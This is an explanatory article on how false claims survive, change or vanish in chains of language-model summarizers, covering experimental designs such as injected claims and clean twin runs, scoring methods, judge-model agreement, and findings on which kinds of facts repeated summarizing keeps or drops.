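# How false claims survive, change or disappear in chains of language-model summarizers

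## What a summarizer chain is and what can happen to a false claim in it

A summarizer chain is a sequence of calls to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) in which the first call summarizes an original document and each later call rewrites or shortens the previous call's output. Each call is a stage, numbered from 1 to n, and a handoff is the passing of text from one stage to the next. The reader sees only the last stage's output. A false claim that gets into the text early becomes part of the next stage's input, and it may reach the final output intact, altered or not at all.

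Psychologists studied this arrangement in people long before language models existed. In the serial reproduction experiments that Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, one person retold a story, a second person retold that version, and so on. The retellings grew simpler and their meaning shifted, according to *Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025), which reports a new version of the experiment with both people and models. In its longest chains, five people or five model calls in turn wrote a summary of 50 to 60 words, each working only from the previous summary. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West had earlier run a similar cascade with crowd workers and medical abstracts, described in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019). *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) reviews other research on human communication, which found that expressed uncertainty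 fades with repetition and that claims become separated from their sources.

The parallel is limited because Bartlett's participants worked from memory, whereas a model has the whole previous text in its input while it writes. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain why a caveat is missing from a model's summary.

### What each stage receives

Acharjee and colleagues write the chain as a set of nested functions. If S₀ is the original text and Tᵢ is the rewriting at stage i, the final text is Sₙ = Tₙ(Tₙ₋₁(…T₁(S₀))). When each text depends only on the one just before it, a theorem called the data processing inequality implies that the text's information about the original can stay the same or fall at each stage, but cannot rise. So once an error has replaced a true figure, and nothing else in the text indicates what that figure was, no later stage can recover it from its input.

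The assumption is not quite true of real models, because they can also draw on what they learned in training. That may include the height of Everest, but probably not what a county paid to fix a bridge.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains closely match the chain the theorem describes. Each of their 100 stages is a fresh call with no memory, and it receives only the previous stage's output and a fixed instruction to share the important parts. This design is a last-message chain. In an accumulated-context chain, each stage sees the original request and all earlier outputs. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) uses an accumulated-context chain. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a similar software pipeline, in which model calls act as product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer in a fixed order, and each step receives everything the earlier steps produced.

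In a last-message chain, deletion of a false claim is nearly final. If stage 3 drops the claim, stage 4 never receives it, and the claim can return only if a model makes it up again. With accumulated context, stage 4 still receives stage 2's output, including the false claim. But it also receives any earlier output that gave the true version.

A stage has source access if it can read the original document or evidence as well as the previous summary. This differs from accumulated context: if the original request was only a question, a stage can receive every earlier output and still have nothing to check them against.

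### Where such chains run

News is the most familiar setting. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe reports that one model condenses, another rewrites and a third reformats for a different audience. Some newsrooms now do this kind of rewriting themselves. The American newspaper company McClatchy uses a tool called the Content Scaling Agent to turn its reporters' stories into alternate versions, and it tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". The Sacramento Bee then published an error in an article made with the tool, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. A news digest that summarizes the rewritten article adds a second stage, so a chain can form without anyone planning it.

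Many documents are too long for a model to take in at once. A common way to summarize them, hierarchical merging, is to cut the document into chunks, summarize each chunk, then join neighboring summaries and summarize those, until one summary is left. These steps form a tree, and the route from any one chunk to the final summary is a chain. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, applied this method to court files averaging about 156,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). With chunks of 8,000 tokens, a file of that length needs about twenty summaries at the bottom level. Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, which are statements a model makes up without support. To counter this, they bring passages of the source back in at each merge.

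A third setting, less visible to readers, is the history of an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a long task step by step. An agent eventually fills the space available for its history. The usual solution, documented in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, is for the model to write a summary that replaces the older turns of the conversation, which it can do again when the conversation grows long. Each new summary covers the previous summary and everything since, so this is a chain in which new material enters at every stage. Min and Chen (2026) point out in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* that after each compression, the summary is the agent's only record of the stretch it covers.

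Research pipelines divide the work among several models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes subagents that search in parallel and condense their findings for a lead agent, which compiles the answer. Anthropic's engineers recommend letting subagents save some results as files and pass on references to them, to reduce what they call a "game of telephone". Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a strictly sequential pipeline for financial analysis. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, which none of the later roles have. An analyst then computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency.

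The stages in these systems do different tasks. A summarizer has to leave out information, Singh and Pawar's analyst has to add it, and the agents of Jamshidi and colleagues revise an answer. Applying results from one kind of pipeline to another is therefore an inference.

### Faithful to the input, false about the world

A summary is faithful if it agrees with the text it summarizes, whether or not that text is true. A text is factually accurate if it agrees with the world, or with the original source. For a single summary of a reliable document, the two properties mostly coincide, which is why people use the words loosely. In a chain, they differ from the first error onward, because a perfectly faithful summary of a false text is also false.

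An example from Acharjee and colleagues shows this, though they use it for another purpose. Their starting "fact" is that Lionel Messi scored the winning goal for Argentina in the 2022 World Cup final. In the first rewrite he secures the victory with a goal, in the next he helps Argentina win, and in the last he scores a hat-trick, which they mark as the hallucination. But the starting sentence is also false, because the match ended 3–3 and Argentina won on penalties. The first rewrite, which they count as keeping the meaning, therefore faithfully repeats a false claim. The second is less faithful but true, because it leaves out the claim that Messi's goal won the match.

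Zeng (2026) found the same thing in a controlled experiment, reported in *Faithful, Not Corrective*. A small model relayed a work briefing through six stages, with instructions to pass on the complete contents. After stage 3, Zeng replaced one person's name with a name that appeared nowhere in the briefing. Three stages later, the wrong name was still in the text in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the message format. Nothing else in the briefing pointed to the right name, so the model had no way to correct it. If a stage had restored the right name by luck, its output would strictly have been unfaithful to its input.

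An unfaithful claim isn't necessarily false either. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources, though some of those claims may well be true.

One measure meant to track truth can improve while another gets worse. In the three-agent chains of Jamshidi and colleagues, the hallucination score, which rises when claims fail to match a set of reference facts, fell from 0.422 to 0.272 between the first agent and the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Someone looking only at the hallucination score would have concluded that the text was getting more accurate.

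### Injected claims and unprompted errors

To follow a false claim through a chain, researchers usually insert it themselves at a known stage. This is called an injected claim. Singh and Pawar had a program alter 346 figures right after stage 1. *From Spark to Fire* uses a less direct method, adding an instruction that causes one agent to produce the error at the first step. An injected claim survives if its false content is present in the final text, in the same words or others.

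Errors that models make unprompted are messier than planted ones. In one of Min and Chen's cases, a user asked an agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The model that compressed the agent's history recorded the remaining task as sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title it had found. The error came from a slight change of meaning in a to-do item, which a program for altering figures would not have produced.

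Min and Chen's counts also show that an error at the end of a chain is poor evidence that an earlier one survived. They counted decisions and to-do items in the summaries that had no source in the agent's results, though not all of these were false. Only 20.5 percent of these entries reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3 percent three summaries later. Yet every summary contained about four of them, because the model kept writing new ones. Unless a known false claim was injected, a surviving error looks the same as a new one.

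Injecting false claims is the cleaner method, but the survival rates it measures may differ somewhat from those of errors that occur in practice. An altered figure is arbitrary, whereas an unprompted error was plausible enough for a model to generate, so another call to the same model may be less likely to reject it.

### A bridge repair in four summaries

The following example is invented. A county publishes a short report:

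> The county reopened Mill Lane bridge on 3 May after eleven weeks of repairs. The work cost 4.2 million dollars against a budget of 4 million. The county engineer said corroded bearings may have caused the overrun. Two council members have asked for a review of the contract.

Four stages summarize it in a last-message chain. After stage 1, an experimenter changes 4.2 million to 6.8 million and touches nothing else.

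| Stage | Summary | Fate of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mill Lane bridge reopened on 3 May. Repairs cost 4.2 million dollars against a budget of 4 million; the county engineer said corroded bearings may be to blame. Two council members want a review. | Correct when written. The experimenter then changes it to 6.8 million. |
| 2 | Mill Lane bridge is open again. The county spent 6.8 million dollars on repairs budgeted at 4 million, possibly because of corroded bearings. Two council members want a review. | The false figure stays, in a reworded sentence. |
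| 3 | Repairs to Mill Lane bridge ran 70 percent over budget because of corroded bearings, and council members want a review. | The figure is gone. A percentage computed from it has taken its place; the true overrun was 5 percent. |
| 4 | Repairs to Mill Lane bridge went far over budget, and council members want a review. | No number is left, but the false impression is. |

Stages 2 and 4 are faithful to what they received. Stage 3 gets the arithmetic right, and its only error is dropping "possibly". The final text doesn't contain "6.8", but the injected claim has survived in the sense defined above, because "far over budget" fits a cost of 6.8 million and not one of 4.2 million. Someone could reasonably call this a borderline case.

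### The fates of a false claim

At any stage, a summarizer can copy a false claim word for word, reword it, make it sound more or less certain, derive another claim from it, delete it or correct it. It can also do more than one of these at once. At stage 3 of the bridge chain, for example, the summarizer turns the false cost into a percentage and removes the hedge from the explanation for it.

Whether a summarizer keeps a false claim word for word or rewords it matters mainly to someone searching for the claim. "The work cost 6.8 million" and "the county spent 6.8 million on repairs" misinform a reader equally, but a search for the exact wording of one will miss the other.

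A change of firmness alters how certain a claim sounds but not its content. In an example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a chest X-ray report lists a lung disease as one possible explanation of a finding, and a model's paraphrase presents the disease as the cause. Most of the models tested in the paper raised the expressed certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Summarizers can also drop attributions, as happens to "the county engineer said" at stage 2. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) compares models' summaries of real events with their retellings of the same events as stories, and reports that the summaries lost attribution more often.

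A model can also write more cautiously about a false claim and still pass the whole claim on to the next model. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) distinguishes whether an article contains a false claim from the stance it takes toward that claim. The article may endorse the claim, quote and reject it, or attribute it to someone without judging whether it is true. Liu had models write articles over five rounds from a mix of accurate and inaccurate material, and compared runs in which earlier articles were reused as input with runs in which they were not. By the last round, complete false claims were 7.29 percentage points more frequent in the runs that reused articles, while outright endorsement was 8.33 points less frequent.

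A derived claim is a new statement that depends on the false one. Singh and Pawar illustrate this with Boeing's cost of goods sold, altered from 63.1 to 71.2 billion dollars. The analyst computes an 8.3 percent yearly increase from the altered figure, the writer describes this as "significant cost headwinds", and the reviewer approves the result as sound. Correcting the altered figure at that point would not correct the percentage or the claim about headwinds.

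Deleting a false claim often has nothing to do with catching the error. A stage that cuts the bridge report to a single sentence about the reopening removes the false cost, but it would have removed the true cost too. Jamshidi and colleagues also mention replacement, where a different statement takes the claim's place. If 6.8 million became 8.6 million, an unprompted error would have replaced the injected claim.

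Correction restores the true content. A stage with source access can do this by looking up the county's report. Without source access, it needs another clue, such as a second figure that doesn't fit. Correction without source access does seem to happen, since Singh and Pawar recorded a correction rate of 26.6 percent in a pipeline with no checks between stages. A summary can also repeat the false claim while correcting it. A summary stating that the repair cost 4.2 million, "not 6.8 million as first reported", is accurate, but the next stage could keep either number when it shortens that sentence.

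## How the survival of a claim is measured

Experimenters usually choose a claim with a known true value, replace that value with a false one, run the chain with and without the change, and score the text after every stage. A person can score a few short summaries by hand, but Zeng's relay experiments left 8,100 messages to score, so a program or another model has to do it, and both make mistakes.

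### Choosing and planting the claim

The experimenter first needs a list of the facts in the source text. Zeng made up twelve facts, such as a ticket's owner or a port number, and used a template to turn them into a briefing. Because the facts are fictional, a model that scores the messages can't fill in a missing one from its training. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news article about library renovations and marked 26 elements in it, including the mayor's name and the 6–3 council vote. Singh and Pawar used real company filings, which are more realistic, but a model may have learned some of the figures in training.

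In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed each claim through five summarizers. They used claims that the evidence in a fact-checking dataset neither supports nor contradicts, so some may be true. Their chains therefore show how much a claim changes, which is not quite the same as whether a false claim survives.

The false version should differ from the true one in a single respect. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a model change one entity, relation, date or quantity with a minimal edit. Zeng's program replaces every occurrence of a name, since a leftover would give later stages a clue to the original. But it can only replace a name that is still in the text, and by stage 3 a small model had already lost the name in 36 of 200 chains. Those chains drop out of the experiment, so the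 survival rate describes only chains that had kept the name until then, probably the ones where the model was copying well.

### The clean twin run

A clean twin run is the same chain without the injected claim. Suppose the false cost disappears from 30 of 100 bridge chains, and the true cost disappears from 28 of the 100 clean twins. Only the difference of two percentage points could be due to the claim being false, so the 30 disappearances alone are not evidence that the summarizers noticed something wrong.

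Zeng runs the first three stages once, copies the resulting text, changes the name in one copy and sends both copies through the last three stages. Because both branches share the first three stages, those stages cannot explain a difference between them. Comparing the other eleven facts across the branches also shows whether the wrong name causes them to be changed or lost.

The clean run doesn't have to be free of errors, because Yu and colleagues grade the severity of errors in both outputs and subtract the clean run's grade from that of the run with the injected error. This removes mistakes that both runs contain. The result can be negative if the run with the injected error ends up better by chance. Models pick their words partly at random, so two runs from the same text usually differ a little, and a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

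### Scoring every stage

The final text shows whether the claim survived. Scoring every stage also shows where it was lost and lets an experimenter estimate the retention rate r, the probability that a claim present in a stage's input is still present in its output. If 40 chains contain the false cost after stage 2, and 34 of those still contain it after stage 3, the estimate of r for stage 3 is 0.85.

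Cao and Dou compare each output with the original claim as well as with the previous version. Small changes can add up, and a scorer that only compares consecutive versions might miss this. It might accept a change from "may have caused" to "probably caused", and then from "probably caused" to "caused", although together they remove the original claim's uncertainty.

A result that never changes from stage to stage is worth checking. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents summarized their history five times in a row, and the presence of an injected claim stayed constant in all 54 chains. The researchers checked whether the agents were returning the same text each time and found that every round had produced a different summary. Another constant in the same results, a rate of 0 percent for one agent, was an artifact of the scoring.

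### String match, question answering and claim splitting

The simplest method is an exact string match, which searches for the wording of the false claim. It takes little compute and always gives the same answer, but it misses paraphrases. When a strong model relayed Zeng's briefings as lists of keys and values, string matching found 8.3 percentage points fewer facts than a method that tolerates rewording. Singh and Pawar accept any number within 1 percent of the target. That would still miss "nearly 7 million" when the target is 6.8 million, a difference of 2.9 percent.

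String matching can also count a claim as surviving when the text doesn't make it, as in "4.2 million, not 6.8 million as first reported". With a weak model, Zeng found that string matching gave scores 3 to 5 points too high in three of the five message formats, compared with the other method, apparently because the names and numbers were still in the text but linked to the wrong things.

The other method is question answering. A grader model reads only the stage's output and answers a fixed list of questions, replying "unknown" if the text has no answer, and a program compares the replies with an answer key. Zeng used the same strong grader throughout, so a weak relay model's output was never graded by a weak model. By this measure the wrong name survived in 76 to 86 percent of chains, depending on the format, compared with 83 to 100 percent by string match.

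A grader can misread a text, but a more serious problem is that it checks only what someone thought to ask about. The score also depends on how "unknown" answers are counted. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite news articles 30 times and asked ten questions about each version. Their "misinformation index" is the number of questions whose correct answer a grader can no longer recover, so a missing fact and a falsified fact each add one point. They label a chain "propaganda" if its average is above 3, so a series of short, entirely accurate rewrites that leave out four of the ten facts would get that label. An experiment on injected claims avoids this problem by counting true, false and unknown answers separately.

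The third method, claim splitting, uses a model to break the text into single factual claims and a judge model to score each one. Jamshidi and colleagues combine the judge's verdict with a comparison against reference facts, then average over all claims in the text. Because claim splitting needs no list of questions, it can catch a derived falsehood that nobody predicted. But the splitting itself can go wrong, for example by dropping "possibly" from "corroded bearings possibly caused the overrun".

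Claim splitting has a larger gap, because it scores only the claims that remain and so misses deleted ones. Asking the judge to look for omissions doesn't help much. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges transcripts of medical consultations with pairs of notes, one clean and one with a single flaw. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the notes apart when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Detection improved when the method first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions. Question answering can detect missing facts because its fixed list of questions serves the same purpose as the list of facts.

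### Three verdicts on one bridge summary

The third summary in the bridge chain reads, "Repairs to Mill Lane bridge ran 70 percent over budget because of corroded bearings, and council members want a review." Suppose its clean twin differs only in giving the true overrun, 5 percent.

| Instrument | Check | Injected run | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | Does the text contain "6.8 million"? | No | No |
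| Question answering | What did the repairs cost? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Question answering | How far over budget were they? | 70 percent (false) | 5 percent (true) |
| Claim splitting | How many claims are false or unsupported? | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

According to the string match, the false claim disappeared at stage 3. Question answering gives the same result or the opposite one, depending on the question. Claim splitting finds two bad claims. One of them, the unhedged statement about the bearings, also appears in the clean twin, so only the other comes from the injected figure.

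The claim-splitting result also depends on which text the judge is given. A judge given the county's report should reject the 70 percent figure, but one given only the stage 2 summary should accept it, because it is then testing faithfulness to that summary.

### How an average improves when nothing is corrected

Jamshidi and colleagues measure a whole chain with an amplification factor, which is the last stage's error score divided by the first stage's. A value below 1 means the score fell. The factor was 0.645 for their three-agent chains.

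The trouble is that the error score is an average over whatever claims the text contains. Take a first summary with ten claims, four of them false, for a score of 0.4. Three quite different chains could end with the same factor:

| What the later stages do | True claims left | False claims left | Last score | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct two false claims | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Delete three false claims and two true ones | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
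| Keep everything and add ten true claims | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, no stage corrected anything, and in the last row every false claim survived. The factor can also rise without any new errors. If the later stages delete four true claims and keep the rest, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.67.

When a chain starts without errors, its first score is zero, and one of the formulas in Jamshidi and colleagues' paper uses the last score as the factor. That score can't be higher than 1, so a chain that starts at zero and ends at 0.3 would count as an improvement even though it gained errors.

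The fall in their own chains came more from correction and weakening than from deletion. Between one agent and the next, they classified 35.2 percent of the claims they followed as corrected, 19.4 percent as weakened and 11.4 percent as deleted. But the fall also reflects a change of model. Their averages for each model match the averages for each position exactly, which means that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 70B last in these three-agent chains. When they tried other orders, the two chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, lower than the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it wrote first, so the chain seems to account for some of the improvement.

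Cao and Dou sort outputs into separate categories using a model that estimates whether one statement implies another. They run it in both directions between the output and the original claim. If each implies the other, they are equivalent. If only the output implies the original, the claim has expanded, and if only the original implies the output, it has contracted. If neither implies the other, the claim has drifted or is lost. Contradictions are counted separately. In chains that used one model throughout, the share of equivalent outputs fell from 74.7 percent after stage 1 to 62.7 percent after stage 5. An expanded output still contains the original claim, so survival can also be measured as the combined share of equivalent and expanded outputs, which fell less, from 84.7 to 77.3 percent.

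### How far judge models agree

Yu and colleagues tested their judge before relying on it. They took pairs of outputs for 200 questions, one from a run with an injected error and one from a run without. Two strong models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, graded every output from 0 to 4 for several kinds of error, each using two prompts. The researchers averaged the difference in grade within each pair over prompts and models, and used the result as the reference for testing cheaper judges.

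They measured agreement with Lin's concordance correlation coefficient:

ρ = 2sₓᵧ / (sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the changes in grade according to two judges, sₓᵧ is their covariance, sₓ² and sᵧ² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. Identical scores give 1. The last term lowers the result if one judge consistently reports larger changes than the other, a difference that an ordinary correlation would not reflect.

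For factual errors, agreement was 0.99 between the two prompts and 0.93 between the two strong models, and the chosen judge, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, agreed with the reference at 0.87. For hallucination, the figures were 0.89, 0.75 and 0.60. Judgments of source faithfulness were thus less stable across both prompts and models, a drawback for research on summarizers, which often needs to measure faithfulness. The audit doesn't cover the paper's earlier prediction results, which used a different scoring method. For those, the judge received a description of the injected error and an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

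The figure of 0.87 measures agreement with other models, not accuracy. Model judges do less well when they are compared with people. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judge models with experts on the consistency of 320 summaries and found agreement of 0.639 and 0.532. It used a different coefficient, on which 1 is also perfect agreement. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, and the weakest on up to 29 percent.

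Error rates of this size matter a great deal when the differences between texts are small. Suppose a judge gets 12 percent of sentences wrong, whether they are true or false. It will mark 12 percent of sentences as false in a text with no false sentences, and 15.8 percent in a text where 5 percent are false, so a real difference of 5 points is measured as 3.8. More data would reduce the random scatter but not this shrinkage.

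The problem is worse if the judge's error rate changes along the chain, perhaps because late summaries are shorter or vaguer. If its false alarm rate rose from 12 to 14 percent, it would report about two extra percentage points of error in a text that was just as accurate as before. Factual accuracy fell by about that much in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains. Their significance tests make chance an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out a judge that scores late texts differently. A clean twin run gives some protection, because a judge that is too harsh on short texts will be too harsh on both twins.

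## What repeated summarizing keeps and what it drops

A summarizer has to leave things out, and nearly everything it leaves out of an ordinary document is true. Whether a false claim survives therefore depends partly on whether it is the kind of content that summaries usually keep. For example, if summaries of bridge repairs usually give the cost, they will usually include a wrong cost too, because it appears in the document in place of the right one.

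This process is selection, in much the same sense that researchers use the word when they study how stories spread among people. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes content biases, the tendency to remember and pass on some kinds of information more than others, as one form of cultural selection. Selection doesn't require any judgment about truth. A program that kept only the first sentence of every report would also be selecting, and it would pass on any falsehood in that sentence.

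### One news story after 100 handoffs

Ghafouri and Ferrara measured selection over 100 handoffs with their article about the library renovations. They ran the chain 100 times from the same 195-word text, using Gemini 3.0 Flash for every call. They instructed the model to share the important parts but set no length limit, so it could have passed on the whole article.

On average, only 8.8 of the 26 marked elements (34 percent) remained at the end. About two thirds were gone after 20 handoffs, and the count then stayed close to nine for the other 80. The text shrank to about 50 words. A final model call rewrote the result for a human reader, but this changed the average by only 0.1 of an element and did not restore what was lost.

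| Type of element | Number in the article | Survival after 100 handoffs | Half-life in handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place name | 1 | 100 percent | over 100 |
| Organization | 1 | 50 percent | over 100 |
| Sum of money | 1 | above 50 percent | over 100 |
| Other quantities | 3 | above 50 percent | over 100 |
| Dates | 4 | 35 percent | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count | 1 | 30 percent | 7 to 57 |
| People's names | 3 | 25 to 50 percent | 7 to 57 |
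| Percentages | 4 | below 25 percent | 1 to 3 |
| Quotes | 2 | below 25 percent | 1 to 3 |
| Duration | 1 | below 25 percent | 1 to 3 |
| Arguments people made | 3 | below 25 percent | 1 |
| Hedges | 2 | below 25 percent | 1 |

The half-life is the number of handoffs after which half the elements of a type are gone. Hedges had one of the shortest half-lives, but the only two on the list were "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns". If a hedge counted as surviving only if those exact words remained, a rewording such as "may rise" would have counted as a loss, and the true half-life would be longer.

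Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains deleted information and did not replace it. They cite the falling word count and a score of about 0.78 for similarity in meaning between the late texts and the original. This is good evidence against padding but weak evidence against wrong figures, because replacing 4.7 million with 7.4 million would not affect the word count and would hardly affect the similarity score.

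### The type of a fact and its role in the story

The survival rates come from a single article, and several rows of the table each describe only one element of it. For example, "Place names survived in 100 percent of chains" means that all 100 chains still mentioned Riverside, which is unsurprising because the story is about what Riverside is going to do.

Type, position and importance also overlap. The city, the council, the 4.7 million dollars and the three libraries are all in the opening paragraph, which describes what is happening. All four percentages are in the second half. But an early position was not enough to save the "two years" that the project will take, which is in the first sentence and disappeared within a few handoffs in most chains.

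A test with human readers helps to separate the effect of a fact's type from the effect of its importance. Ghafouri and Ferrara had about 200 people read either the original article or a version from the end of the chain, then asked them four factual questions. Readers of the original answered 81 percent correctly, compared with 42 percent for readers of the late version. Most readers of the late version knew what share of residents support the project (88 percent correct) and how large the investment was (78 percent), but almost none knew how many jobs it would create (2 percent) or which councilman had voted against it (1 percent).

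These results don't follow the pattern in the table, where percentages mostly vanished and quantities mostly lasted. The level of support is a percentage, and the number of jobs is a quantity. Both findings can hold because a type's average can hide large differences between its members. If the 62 percent support figure survived in nearly every chain and the other three percentages in none, the average for percentages would still be just under 25 percent. A figure's role in the story therefore probably predicts its survival better than its type does. The support figure measures how the town feels about the plan, while the 35 jobs are one of several benefits.

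How well a claim survives also depends on what else is in the text. In a separate experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara passed along texts that each contained four arguments about a policy, two that a judge model had rated as strong and two that it had rated as weak. The strong arguments kept 25 percent of their key terms and the weak ones 14 percent. When each argument was passed along alone, the strong ones kept about 28 percent and the weak ones about 29 percent. A false claim may likewise last longer in a report that contains little else than in one full of more striking facts.

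### Shortening in steps and shortening at once

Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains can't show how much of the loss comes from repetition, because a 50-word version written directly from the article would also lack most of the 26 elements. In a 2019 experiment with crowd workers, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues added a comparison group to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of shortening.

The experiment used 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. In the chains, one worker shortened the abstract to 1,000 characters, another shortened that version to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and finally 64. In the comparison group, workers shortened the original abstract directly to each of these lengths. Each abstract had eight chained and eight direct summaries at each length. The lengths were the same in both groups, so a difference between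 them must come from the intermediate steps. Workers could see the text while they wrote but could not copy and paste it.

The researchers tracked key phrases and facts. Key phrases were single terms or numbers, such as "mortality" or a sample size, that a program could search for. Facts were short statements, such as the study's conclusion. Three workers judged whether each summary gave the fact fully, gave only its essence, left it out or contradicted it.

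The chains kept fewer key phrases than the direct summaries at every length, and they did worst on the most important part of the abstract, its conclusion. The shortfall there was about 25 percentage points according to the paper's introduction, and more than 15 according to its results section. When the summaries were down to 64 characters, 29 percent of the facts that the chains still gave in full were about who took part in the study and 4 percent were conclusions, compared with 14 and 13 percent in the direct summaries.

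That seems to conflict with the library story, where the central facts lasted longest. This is probably because the main point of the library article is a place, a sum and a number of buildings, each of which fits into a word or two, while the main point of a medical abstract is a relation between several things, often with a condition attached. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. In one chain, successive summaries dropped this qualification, and the final one contradicted the study's conclusion. Shortening alone produced this false claim, since nobody had injected one into the text.

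Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also estimated retention rates, which rose from step to step for key phrases but fell for facts. The paper plots these rates without printing the values. The rise makes sense, because a term that one worker thought worth keeping will probably seem worth keeping to the next. Facts are harder to preserve because each needs several words in the right relation to each other, and every step halved the space for them. For example, a summary can keep both "coffee" and "death" but reverse the connection between them.

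The library chains settled at about nine elements because nothing forced the text below 50 words. The falling rate for facts also shows that this plateau is not a useful guide when each stage has to produce a shorter text than the last. In those chains, any fact may eventually be dropped, and a false claim that has survived three stages may still disappear at the fourth.

Summaries written from the best version of the previous step kept most kinds of facts at least as well as direct summaries did. The exceptions were the summarized study's conclusion and its main intervention. A clear 500-character text is easier to shorten correctly than 2,000 characters of medical jargon. A wrong figure could survive for the same reason if an early summary states it clearly and prominently.

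The participants were people, who can misunderstand an abstract or get bored with it, so the sizes of the effects may not be the same for models, but the design works well for them too. When a chain of models loses a false claim, researchers should compare its output with a direct summary of the same length, because a single step might have dropped the claim too.

### Position in the text and the length limit

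Developers can limit the length of a summary by telling the model how many words it may use, which leaves the model to select what to drop. They can also have a program cut off everything past the limit, regardless of its importance.

Both happened in a study by Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, which tested how well AI assistants remember facts over 50 conversations with a simulated user. In one design, the assistant's memory is a summary. After each conversation, the model combines it with the new conversation into a new summary, much as agents do when they compress their history. The summary's word limit is 2 percent of the words in all the conversations so far. If the model exceeds the limit by more than a tenth, it has to rewrite the summary once, and if the second attempt is still too long, a program cuts off the end.

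In the fourth conversation, the user mentioned being loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence, and never brought it up again. Zhu and colleagues followed this one fact through the summaries:

| After conversation | Length of the summary | Position of the brand |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 340 words | word 136, or 40 percent of the way through |
| 30 | 1,255 words | word 1,164, or 93 percent of the way through |
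| 35 | 1,470 words | gone |

The model's second attempt at each of the five summaries after conversation 30 was still too long, so the program cut between 159 and 630 words from the end each time. These cuts probably removed the user's favorite cosmetics brand, which had been near the end. The instructions had told the model to preserve everything about the user's preferred brands word for word, and it had repeated the brand through conversation 30. When Zhu and colleagues asked for the brand after conversation 45, the summary no longer contained it, and the assistant incorrectly answered "PrismAura".

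This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such losses happen. Zhu and colleagues checked for specific facts in such summaries over 18 simulated histories. After the last conversation, 56 percent of the facts were missing from the summaries written by gpt-6-luna, and 88 percent from those written by the older gpt-4o-mini. They don't break these losses down by position, and some of the facts may never have entered a summary. When the models instead kept a notebook and edited individual notes, only 9 percent of the facts were missing with gpt-6-luna, but 76 percent were still missing with gpt-4o-mini. The notebook's instructions set no limit on its total length, which may explain part of the difference between notebooks and summaries.

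Whether a claim drifts toward the end depends on where the model puts new material. The brand moved back because the model placed newer material ahead of it. If a model adds new material at the end instead, a program that trims the end will remove the newest claims and keep the oldest, including any false ones. In a chain that only shortens a fixed document, no new material pushes a claim back, but a hard length limit still cuts the last sentences. In the county's report on Mill Lane bridge, that limit would cut the request for a review of the contract well before it cut the cost.

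### What earlier experiments found about content and tone

The first such experiments on language models used systems that are now several generations old and addressed somewhat different questions. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) took stories from earlier studies of people and had the January 2023 version of ChatGPT summarize them. Each experiment had five chains of three steps. They prompted the model to make the story shorter and allowed it to omit information.

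Like the people in the original studies, ChatGPT kept some kinds of content more than others:

| Content kept more often | Compared with | Difference in the share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of danger in a product report | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 points |
| Information about social relationships | Information about other matters | 32 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
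| Negative, social or biologically strange details in a myth | Other details | 8 points |
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that don't | 6 points |

In the product report, for example, the warning that a running shoe's straps could cause sprained ankles outlasted the remark that its fabric might smell. The model also mostly resolved ambiguous details in a negative direction. One story mentions a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. A summary that calls him a thief would add a claim the story doesn't make.

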